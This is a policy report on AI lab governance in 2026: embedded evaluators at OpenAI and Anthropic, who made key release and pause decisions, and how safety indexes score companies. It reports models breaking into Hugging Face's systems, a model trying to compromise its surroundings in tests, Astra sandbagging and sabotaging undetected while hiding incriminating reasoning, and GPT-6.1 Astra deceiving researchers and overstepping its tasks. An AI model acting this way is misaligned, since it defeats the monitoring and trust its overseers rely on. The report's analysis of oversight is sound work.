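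METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had given the public a firmer answer than its staff's analysis supported, and outsiders learned this because METR had read both versions.

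METR's check of a judgment about risk was similar to a compliance review but narrower. METR does not appear to have asked whether the right people signed each decision, or when the board was told. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the review that takes place before staff use a new model internally. An outsider could test that process much as Northmere's auditor tested the release gate.

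### OpenAI's embedded assessors

An embedded assessor works inside a company for weeks or months. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving such teams "employee-like" access, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations:

- Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six people working for four months.
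- Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will help to monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring as well.
- Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating.

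Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will work on site with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning and many transcripts from earlier training and tests. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what it got. It says this is not "employee-level" access.

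Disputes go to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee. If that doesn't resolve them, Transluce can raise its concerns with the committee directly. The committee will also receive the complete, unredacted findings. This is probably the most valuable term in the agreement, because the committee otherwise depends heavily on evidence from the managers it oversees.

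The rules on talking to staff are much tighter. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches it without OpenAI's advance approval. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

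After the October dismissals, a list of approved contacts may reassure the people on it, but it leaves everyone else worse off. An engineer who isn't on the list can't tell Apollo that a manager skipped a test without OpenAI finding out.

Apollo also can't publish what an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but can't ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Transluce accepted a further restriction and can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The Hugging Face attack began during internal use, so the public may learn least about the period when the danger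 is greatest.

OpenAI's protocol also covers conflicts of interest, with disclosures and cooling-off periods. Goodfire is a difficult case because, according to a press report cited by Mowshowitz, OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

None of the four published assignments includes checking whether OpenAI's managers followed the *Preparedness Framework* when they approved a model. The assessors will learn about models, tests and monitors, and they may come across evidence of a broken rule.

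No results from the programme had appeared by the end of November. Transluce's pilot was not due to begin until December, and Apollo's work will run into 2027. Anthropic started earlier. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic had given METR's team desks and company equipment by October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names Accenture and SecureBio as evaluators.

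It is unclear whether any other company has done the same. Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI took part in a lighter exercise, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and answered questions about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved what it could make public.

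### Who pays, who sets the scope and who can publish

An honest reviewer can still lack the independence to be useful. The terms of a review show how much a company could do to prevent an unwelcome finding.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who sets the scope | Who can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | The company | The board approves the plan | Usually nobody; the report goes to the board |
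| OpenAI's outside testers, 2025 terms | OpenAI offers payment, and some testers decline it | The testers choose their methods; OpenAI controls access | The tester, with OpenAI's written approval |
| METR at Anthropic, autumn 2026 | No fee; Anthropic supplied free use of its models | METR assessed research speed; Anthropic limited its access | METR, after Anthropic's redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | No fee; OpenAI covers computing and workspace | The two agreed it; OpenAI decides on further access | Transluce, after redactions, on released models only |

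Payment is the smallest problem here, but it could become a larger one. METR and Transluce took no fee, and OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) ruled out payments that depend on the result. However, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, and that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation. Accenture also earns money by helping clients use AI, so it has more to lose than a nonprofit if it recommends withdrawing a popular model.

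Friendship may influence reviewers more than money does. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor, says that putting auditors alongside employees is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, who has audited about 30 AI companies, shares that worry but says auditors need access to people above all, because being given a million documents is as useless to them as being given none. Companies could reduce the risk by replacing the individual reviewers every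 year or two.

METR's finding about Anthropic's threshold suggests that its social ties haven't silenced it. Gyges's other objections, that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, are harder to answer. Outside evaluators still get access only if the company allows it. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute for testing in the same month that Amodei promised to embed evaluators.

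Outside assessors' right to publish has improved. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that relied on non-public information. METR said OpenAI had not changed METR's conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the work as "robust formal oversight". By November, METR could at least disclose what it had to leave out. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) stated that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could help other developers move faster. That is a fair reason to hide how a company speeds up its research, but readers can't check METR's conclusions without the evidence.

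A compliance review would be much easier to publish, because a competitor would learn almost nothing useful from the dates on which a company tested a model, received a recommendation, made a decision and told its board. If the reviewer could also choose launches to examine from a complete list, the company would find it hard to hide that it had overridden a recommendation.

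## Who decided in practice: tests of authority from 2023 to 2026

Outsiders have no complete list of overrides, so they have to work from the few decisions that became public. The most useful are those that somebody powerful opposed, because a decision that everyone accepts doesn't test anyone's authority. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive in November 2023, met fierce opposition, and gave way within days. The big decisions of 2026, at OpenAI and Anthropic, concerned dangerous models rather than a chief executive's job, but there is little public sign that anyone opposed them.

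### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. The board had the legal power to do this, and investors had no vote on its membership. Four of the six directors made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. The other two were Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who lost his post as board chair and resigned the same day.

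Altman returned four days later, after what Stokel-Walker calls an unprecedented employee revolt and huge pressure from investors. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. The threat was credible because Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power and had rights to use its technology, so it could have continued much of OpenAI's work itself. Employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued the company at roughly $86 billion, and the buyers had little reason to go ahead if Altman and most of the staff left.

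The directors could legally have ignored all this. They would have kept control of an organisation with a few dozen employees, while the people who knew how to build its models did the same work at a company that no nonprofit controlled. The dismissal would have stood without making the technology safer. The directors were also no longer united. Sutskever signed the staff letter on the Monday, three days after voting to remove Altman.

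Under the settlement, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him. As concessions to the departing directors, Altman and Brockman stayed off the new board at first, and Altman agreed to an outside investigation of what had happened.

The law firm WilmerHale completed that investigation in March 2024. It found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had prompted the dismissal. The firm concluded that the directors had acted within their powers, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. It also found that they had moved quickly, without warning important partners or giving him a chance to respond. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, and Altman rejoined the board.

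If the review is right, people who cite the episode as a failed attempt to stop a dangerous model are mistaken. But safety and trust are harder to separate than the finding suggests. Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Bret Taylor, the new chair, responded by citing the review's conclusion that safety concerns did not prompt the dismissal. Both accounts can be true, because directors depend on managers for nearly everything they know about a model. A board that can't believe the chief executive can't oversee safety, even if no particular launch worries it.

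Sutskever's October 2025 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit helps explain why the board was so badly prepared. At the request of other directors, he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Fearing a leak, he sent it in a form that would disappear. Much of his evidence had come from one executive, Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. He said he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year, but described the process as rushed and the board as inexperienced. The directors had enough votes to remove Altman but misjudged how people outside the board would react. Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

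Stokel-Walker notes that exactly how the dispute unfolded is still contested three years later. For anyone designing a safety body, how it ended matters more than what caused it. The OpenAI Foundation can still replace the company's directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. Employees can still leave, and their shares are now worth more. The October 2025 valuation of $500 billion was almost six times the valuation at which staff had been about to sell shares in 2023, so a board that threatened the company's value would put far more of its employees' personal wealth at risk.

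A future board might still do better than the directors did in 2023. It could give a specific reason for its decision, such as a failed safety test, instead of one vague phrase. It could also brief the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who can now enforce agreements with OpenAI. And it would not have to start by dismissing anyone, because the Safety and Security Committee can halt a single release. Employees might well accept a month's delay, even if they would resign over the dismissal of a popular chief executive.

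### The response to the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's computers in July 2026. OpenAI reported on August 18 that it then stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case which other work could resume. A significant number of tasks were still on hold a month later. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure.

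OpenAI has said that the Safety and Security Committee is overseeing the investigation into the attack. That role is separate from deciding what to shut down. In its August account, OpenAI described each pause as the company's own action and did not mention the committee, the Foundation or the board. It is therefore unclear when the committee first heard about the attack, or whether it asked for anything managers had not already decided to do.

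The decision to restart is a better test of the committee's authority than the decision to pause. Pausing was the cautious choice, and OpenAI's reputation had just suffered badly, so few people inside the company had reason to object. On August 28, OpenAI resumed the large reinforcement-learning run it had held back, after adding new safety and security requirements. Managers apparently wrote the requirements and then judged that the run met them. If the committee's approval right covers only releases, OpenAI's strongest safety body had no authority over the kind of work that had just gone wrong.

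Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described greater scrutiny of several developers, including OpenAI, after models escaped their safeguards during tests. The committee's oversight of the OpenAI investigation is the clearest public example of a board body taking part in the response to such an incident, which shows how little companies disclose about their directors' role in emergencies.

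### The release of GPT-6 Astra

On the night of August 6, while still dealing with the attack, OpenAI concluded after several days of tests that it could not rule out that a different model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It told the public the next day. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) also announced a pause on any internal use of Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. On September 1, the company confirmed that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level. It released the model two days later.

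The *Preparedness Framework* gave the decision to Altman or someone he designated, and the committee could have halted the release. OpenAI wrote that "we believe" the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, but did not say who made that judgment. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Mia Glaese, a vice president of research, explained the designation to reporters, but this does not show who made the decision.

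Whoever decided had to weigh mixed evidence. Astra seemed to behave much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, while Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also used what it learned from the Hugging Face attack to build tests of whether a model given a very hard task would instead try to compromise the systems around it. Sol did so in 56% of the tests without its usual safeguards, and Astra in none.

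But Astra was also harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra had more control than Sol over its written reasoning, which OpenAI checks for signs of trouble, and was less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When researchers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI stressed that researchers had instructed the model to do these things, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

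People could reasonably disagree about whether to release a model that behaves better but is harder to catch when it misbehaves. A committee that doubted the good test results would give more weight to the bad news about monitoring, since monitoring is the protection that remains if the tests are wrong. On September 9, six days after the launch, OpenAI added a caution to its detailed safety document, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that observing no failures did not establish that the model would be reliable in other settings. It also clarified how the test informed by the Hugging Face attack related to the model's training. If the committee reviewed the launch, it matters whether its members had heard these qualifications before September 3.

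OpenAI published four posts about Astra's risks between August 7 and the day of the launch. None mentioned the Safety and Security Committee or the Safety Advisory Group, the staff body that is supposed to make a recommendation. The committee may still have been active, since Kolter had testified in May that it had delayed earlier models. It could have asked for some of Astra's four weeks, or it could have read a summary and raised no objection. The posts contain no evidence favoring either possibility.

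OpenAI gave a small group of testers the first access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities and planned to widen access later. It also expected its protections to interrupt some legitimate work, including work unrelated to hacking. Such limits reduce revenue and annoy customers, and the committee can demand them when it is not worried enough to block a model. Knowing who chose them would be particularly revealing, because the committee changed an important launch if it demanded them but may have changed nothing if managers had already chosen them.

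### The withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than four weeks after that launch, at the end of September, OpenAI announced that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October as it had expected. The reason was that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as reported in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

News reports differ on how final the decision was. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) called it a delay and attributed the concerns to OpenAI's researchers, while the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had cancelled the launch. Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (2026), which summarised the Journal's report, said the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected it to be much better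 than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, which would have made those faults more dangerous.

This is the best public evidence that safety findings can stop a product at OpenAI. On September 1 the company had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, so managers could have argued that the next version would be at least as good. Researchers found that it was not, and the launch did not happen. OpenAI seems to have stopped the launch because of reported faults in how the model behaved, which the *Preparedness Framework*'s thresholds were not designed to measure. Those thresholds are based on what a model can do.

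It is less clear who made the decision. The researchers raised the concerns, but under the framework they could only provide evidence, so Altman or a delegate presumably agreed with them. The committee could have required the same result, but there is no public sign that it did. The researchers may have had informal authority. OpenAI depends on people who could easily find work elsewhere, as the board discovered in 2023, and a chief executive would have found it hard to launch a model that his own researchers described as deceptive.

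Their influence had limits. Within days, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni over their handling of sensitive information. The company insists that this was the only reason. Even if it was, the two events show that a company can act on its researchers' findings and still come into conflict with them over whom they tell.

The withdrawal probably cost OpenAI less than it would have cost a company with nothing else to sell. GPT-6 Astra was only a few weeks old, and the company had launched two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before. Later entries on OpenAI's *Safety* page include a safety document for GPT-6.1 Terra on October 26 and the launch of a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, on November 5. The page also links to GPT-6.1 Sol, but not to GPT-6.1 Astra. The decision seems to have held for the model that failed, while OpenAI kept developing the wider family. OpenAI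 hasn't said how much revenue it gave up, and it is unclear whether managers first considered releasing the model with tighter limits, as they had done with its predecessor.

### Anthropic's delay and waiting periods

On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei announced three restraints on Anthropic:

- It had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks.
- It had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.
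- For the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on making future models more capable.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had delayed a training run and would extend the delay if necessary. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. OpenAI's pauses in the summer, by contrast, followed an embarrassing attack and alarming test results.

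Amodei had the formal authority to do all this as chief executive, and the *Responsible Scaling Policy* did not oblige him to. The board could have ordered a delay or overruled one. In the passage that StanislavKrym reproduced, Amodei wrote only that "we recently decided" to require better alignment and security. There is no public sign that the directors or the Long-Term Benefit Trust took part. The directors of a newly listed company would normally hear of a change this large, but they may not have helped decide it.

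It is also unclear whether the decision came before or after Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, eleven days before the announcement, because "recently" could mean either. When the company filed its prospectus in October, Mowshowitz concluded from it that Anthropic would not slow down on its own and that recursive self-improvement was its core business plan. The company had told investors that it would lose to competitors without recursive self-improvement. A rule that keeps the newest model out of capabilities research for two weeks works slightly against that plan.

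Shareholders who disliked the rule could do little about it, because the founders control the general vote. Anthropic's ownership structure may therefore have made the delay easier, because it protected Amodei from people who might have wanted him to go faster. This is not the benefit its defenders usually have in mind. Nobody needed the trust to make him slow down, so the delay is not evidence of whether the trust could.

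### What the delay cost, and what it achieved

In *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, Rojas (2026) reports that the company postponed pretraining its next frontier model and moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models) to projects such as alignment.

Anthropic could keep selling its existing models. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, or nearly $8 billion every six weeks. Pausing sales would have put that revenue at risk immediately, while pausing training puts future sales at risk only if customers move to a competitor with a better model. The pause on general releases is harder to assess, because it could become expensive if the filters take a long time to fix.

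Some readers doubted that the training delay was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished a round of pretraining and planned to spend the next weeks refining the result anyway. Others replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause, and that Anthropic would lose a lot of trust for a small gain. Another commenter said that OpenAI had slowed down by a similar amount because of its own problems that autumn. If so, Anthropic lost less ground than a six-week delay suggests. An outside assessor could settle much of this by checking when Anthropic had scheduled the run and how it used its chips during the delay.

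Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it, sometimes doesn't, and at other times is left no choice by circumstances. His account is fair, and it shows why one decision can't establish how a company will behave under greater pressure.

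Critics were more concerned that the restraints would achieve little. Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considers Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. Anthropic's delay lasts only six weeks, and its smaller-scale research and all of its competitors' work continue during that time.

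The 14-day wait recurs with each new model, so its effect can add up. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Both estimated delays are far shorter than the extra year or two he hoped for in his September essay.

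The wait slows research much less than a full stop would, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a case in which six more generations of models follow once self-improvement takes off. If all capabilities research stopped during each 14-day wait, the total delay might be about 84 days, but Gould and Bostock estimate less than half that. Häggström compares Amodei to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, who slows to 85 when he ought to stop the car.

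Amodei presents the wait as an experiment and a first step, and a company that has tried a short wait may find it easier to accept a longer one. But a delay with so little effect is a weak test of authority, because it gives directors, investors and staff little reason to resist. Nobody yet knows whether Anthropic could keep to a restraint that hurt the company.

### Choosing to stop and being made to stop

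The four main cases look quite different once the question is who objected:

| Decision | Who had formal authority | Known opposition inside the company or from its investors | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissing Altman, November 2023 | The nonprofit's board | Nearly all staff, Microsoft and other investors | No; he returned in four days |
| Releasing GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | The chief executive or a delegate; the committee could halt it | None | Yes |
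| Withdrawing GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | The chief executive or a delegate; the committee could require it | None | Apparently, for that model |
| Delaying Anthropic's training run, November 2026 | The chief executive; the board could overrule him | None | So far; the run could begin in January |

Only the first decision faced a serious test, and it failed. In the other three, managers did what they had chosen. Two of those decisions were cautious, which counts in favour of the people who made them, but they are much weaker evidence of whether anyone could have forced the same decision on managers who disagreed.

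A rough calculation shows how little outsiders learn about a board's authority when a company with a cautious chief executive holds back a dangerous model. Suppose the chief executive, left alone, would hold back such a model 80% of the time. Outsiders will then see the company stop on 80% of such occasions if the board has no real authority, and on 90% if the board has real authority and would step in on half of the occasions when the chief executive wanted to go ahead. An observer who began with even odds on the board's authority and then saw the company stop once should now put the chance that the board has authority at 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%.

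If a reckless chief executive would stop only 20% of the time, and the same board would raise that to 60%, an observer who started at even odds should be 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%, confident in the board's power after a single stop. A stop is therefore better evidence of a board's power when the chief executive seemed determined to launch. Amodei had been calling for a slower pace since September, and OpenAI had already been slowing parts of its own work before it withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra, so both companies were closer to the case of a cautious chief executive than a reckless one.

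A board can also influence a decision without anyone outside noticing. Altman may have held back GPT-6.1 Astra because he expected the committee to do so if he didn't. Kolter's testimony that nobody resisted his committee's requests for delay is consistent with that, but equally consistent with a committee that asks only for what managers are already willing to accept. OpenAI could help outsiders tell which explanation is right by disclosing when the committee first discussed each model and what managers had planned before then.

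Amodei wrote in November that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back". OpenAI and Anthropic chose to hold models back several times in 2026, but no board, trust or safety committee is yet publicly known to have required a chief executive to hold back a model that he wanted to release.

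## Judging a company's arrangements from outside

Many people who want to know how well an AI company controls catastrophic risk will look at a scorecard rather than read the company's charter or follow its lawsuits. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gives companies letter grades, and the French nonprofit SaferAI gives them percentages. Both rely mainly on what companies publish, so they measure formal authority much better than real authority.

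### How the AI Safety Index works

The Summer 2026 edition of the index, still the latest in early December, assesses nine companies on 37 indicators, such as whether a company publishes its whistleblowing policy. The institute's staff collected evidence on each indicator up to June 3, 2026 from company documents, research papers, test results and news reports. They also sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it, but xAI did not, for the first time since the index began.

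Seven outside experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger and the governance scholar Robert Trager, then graded the companies in six domains. Each expert graded only the domains that matched their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The experts graded against a written standard rather than ranking the companies. A C for safety frameworks, for example, means a framework outlines risks and safeguards but lacks clear thresholds or detail on governance.

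The institute converts the letter grades to numbers on the American college scale, where a B is 3.0 and a C is 2.0. It averages the experts' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores.

Three of the governance domain's four indicators concern whistleblowing: whether the company's policy is public, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated staff who spoke up. The fourth covers the company's legal structure and whether it contains enforceable commitments to put safety ahead of profit.

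The existential safety domain also has four indicators: the company's published strategy, its monitoring and control of models used internally, its own safety research, and its support for outside researchers. None of them covers who can stop a model. That is assessed mainly in the safety frameworks domain, where one of the four indicators is risk governance.

| Company | Governance | Existential safety | Main reasons |
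|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | D+ | Publishes a whistleblowing policy; does substantial safety research but is "racing towards recursive self-improvement" |
| OpenAI | C | D+ | Publishes a whistleblowing policy, but its record doesn't match it; same criticism on self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind | C- | D | Staff have complained of retaliation; does safety research but has no explicit strategy |
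| Meta | D+ | F | Enforces a non-disparagement agreement; has only started to engage with extreme risks |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | Retaliated against a whistleblower; little credible strategy |
| xAI | F | F | No public whistleblowing policy; little sign of work on existential safety |
| Z.ai, DeepSeek, Mistral | F | F | Little to assess in either domain |

The text of the index says that no company exceeds a C- on existential safety, and the best grade in its table is lower still, a D+. The institute found no company with an explicit public strategy for keeping AI under control once it matches or exceeds human abilities, or with a published numerical limit on the chance of losing control. The top three companies scored above the rest because of their research and their support for outsiders.

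One reviewer objected to relying on interpretability because "detection is not prevention". Similarly, directors who learn that a model is dangerous still need the power to stop it.

The governance grades depend heavily on disclosure. Reviewers cited retaliation at Alibaba Cloud but not at Z.ai, yet Alibaba Cloud got the better grade. Z.ai had no public whistleblowing policy and skipped that part of the survey, while Alibaba Cloud had a public code of ethics. Some reviewers found little to evaluate at the companies that disclosed the least, and others noted that these companies also had no reported incidents.

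Anthropic's governance grade has also changed, from an A- in the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2025 edition to a B- that winter and a B now. The Long-Term Benefit Trust lost its majority on Anthropic's board on May 22, 2026, twelve days before the institute stopped collecting evidence. Readers can't tell from the grade alone whether any reviewer took that into account.

### A D+ inside a C+

Anthropic's overall grade is a C+, the highest in the index. Its six domain grades are C+ for risk assessment, B- for current harms, B- for safety frameworks, D+ for existential safety, B for governance and B+ for information sharing. In numbers, the average is

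(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) ÷ 6 = 2.55.

The institute's published score is 2.66. The gap probably arises because the institute averages the domain scores before converting them to letters. Both numbers fall in the C+ range, which starts at 2.3 and ends where B- starts, at 2.7.

Anthropic's overall grade would have been the same even if the reviewers had given it an F for existential safety, the domain that deals with human extinction. An F counts as zero, so the average would have been 14.0 ÷ 6 = 2.33, still a C+.

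Averaging the domain grades suits a customer who cares about privacy, honesty and safety alike, but it makes much less sense for catastrophic risk, because publishing a model's instructions does not make up for losing control of it. The institute could instead cap the overall grade at the company's lowest domain grade. Anthropic and OpenAI would then tie at D+, Google DeepMind would get a D, and everyone else would fail. But that rule would give Meta, which has a safety framework, the same grade as Mistral, which has not published one. Readers are better off ignoring the overall grade and looking at the grade for the domain that matters to them.

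### Scoring the text of safety frameworks

In SaferAI's narrower study from December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies on their published safety frameworks alone, using 65 criteria. The criteria are adapted from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total score: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the people who do this work.

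A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 50% on one it covers moderately well and 100% on one where its treatment is exemplary. Wording such as "we will" scores higher than "we may". Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and the median was 18%.

SaferAI had already released ratings on 65 criteria in July 2025, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), and updated its online ratings again in July 2026. The study publishes a reason for each of its 780 scores, which helps readers trace a score back to its source.

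The risk governance group comes closest to addressing who decides. It covers decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency.

| Company | Risk governance score | Some of the reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | An executive risk officer (75%); outside compliance reviews about once a year (75%) |
| G42 | 38% | A risk committee of managers (90%); yearly external audits (90%) |
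| OpenAI | 35% | A staff advisory group (90%); no internal audit of AI risk (0%) |
| Microsoft | 25% | Named owners for risks (75%); internal audit (50%) |
| xAI | 16% | No structured reports to senior management or the board (0%) |
| Meta | 15% | No internal audit of AI risk (0%) |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | Only a vague reference to corporate governance bodies (10%) |

A company that copied its peers' best provision on every criterion would score 75% on governance and 39% on risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues think this may be because companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, while nobody yet knows how to measure many AI risks. If so, the low governance scores mean that companies haven't adopted methods that already exist. But a company can also copy a provision's text without changing who makes its decisions.

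Scores can also fall when nothing inside a company has changed. Google DeepMind's framework once named the three councils that might approve a response to a dangerous capability. Version 3.0 replaced the names with "appropriate governance function", and SaferAI lowered the company's score for advice and challenge. The lower score is fair even if the councils kept meeting as before, because outsiders can no longer tell which body to ask about.

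### Why 45% says little about a committee

Two of the criteria deal with board-level oversight. One asks whether the company has a board committee for risk, and the other whether any body outside the board also oversees management. OpenAI scored 90% on the first and 0% on the second. If the two count equally, its score for oversight is

(90% + 0%) ÷ 2 = 45%.

SaferAI gave Anthropic 25% for its board and 75% for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an average of 50%. That rates Anthropic's oversight slightly above OpenAI's, although OpenAI's committee has explicit power to halt a release and the trust does not. SaferAI's scores don't include this power because it comes from OpenAI's memorandum with California's attorney general, and SaferAI scored only the framework.

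OpenAI's 90% is based on a short passage in its framework about the Safety and Security Committee and the board. Naver, a South Korean internet company, also scored 90%, for saying that its board or risk committee makes the final decision. SaferAI didn't require evidence that either company's committee had done anything. OpenAI would have scored 45% whether its committee had never met or had blocked five models against the chief executive's wishes.

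### How far to trust the scores

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge the weakness of scoring documents, since a company may do more or less than it publishes. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model. xAI still scored 50% for the tone set by its leaders, partly because its framework warns that people fear losing control of AI. The institute's reviewers, who also looked at conduct, gave xAI an F for governance.

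Published text still matters in its own right. Companies can be fined under state law for breaking their own frameworks, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what would count as a violation. Outsiders can also compare old and new versions of a promise. And because companies have strong reason to advertise good arrangements, the absence of an arrangement from a framework is some evidence that the company lacks it, which makes low scores more informative than high ones.

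A company may use its framework mainly to develop its own methods, in which case words like "may" are a reasonable response to uncertainty. Stelling and colleagues accept this but conclude that such language makes a framework much less useful for holding the company to account.

The index draws on more than frameworks, but the institute can't check companies' survey answers. For example, much of Google's high whistleblowing score rests on the company's own description of an unpublished policy. However, the institute publishes the answers, so an employee who knows that one is false can contradict it.

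Reviewers' discretion matters most near the boundary between two grades. OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 in the Future of Life Institute's Winter 2025 edition to 2.28 in the Summer 2026 edition, which took it from a C+ to a C, though C+ still appears in the text of the later edition. Suppose four reviewers grade a domain and one of them lowers a grade from B to C+, a drop of 0.7. The domain score falls by 0.7 ÷ 4 = 0.175, and the overall score by 0.175 ÷ 6, or about 0.03. One reviewer's change of mind about one domain could therefore account for OpenAI's whole decline. Individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't check whether that happened.

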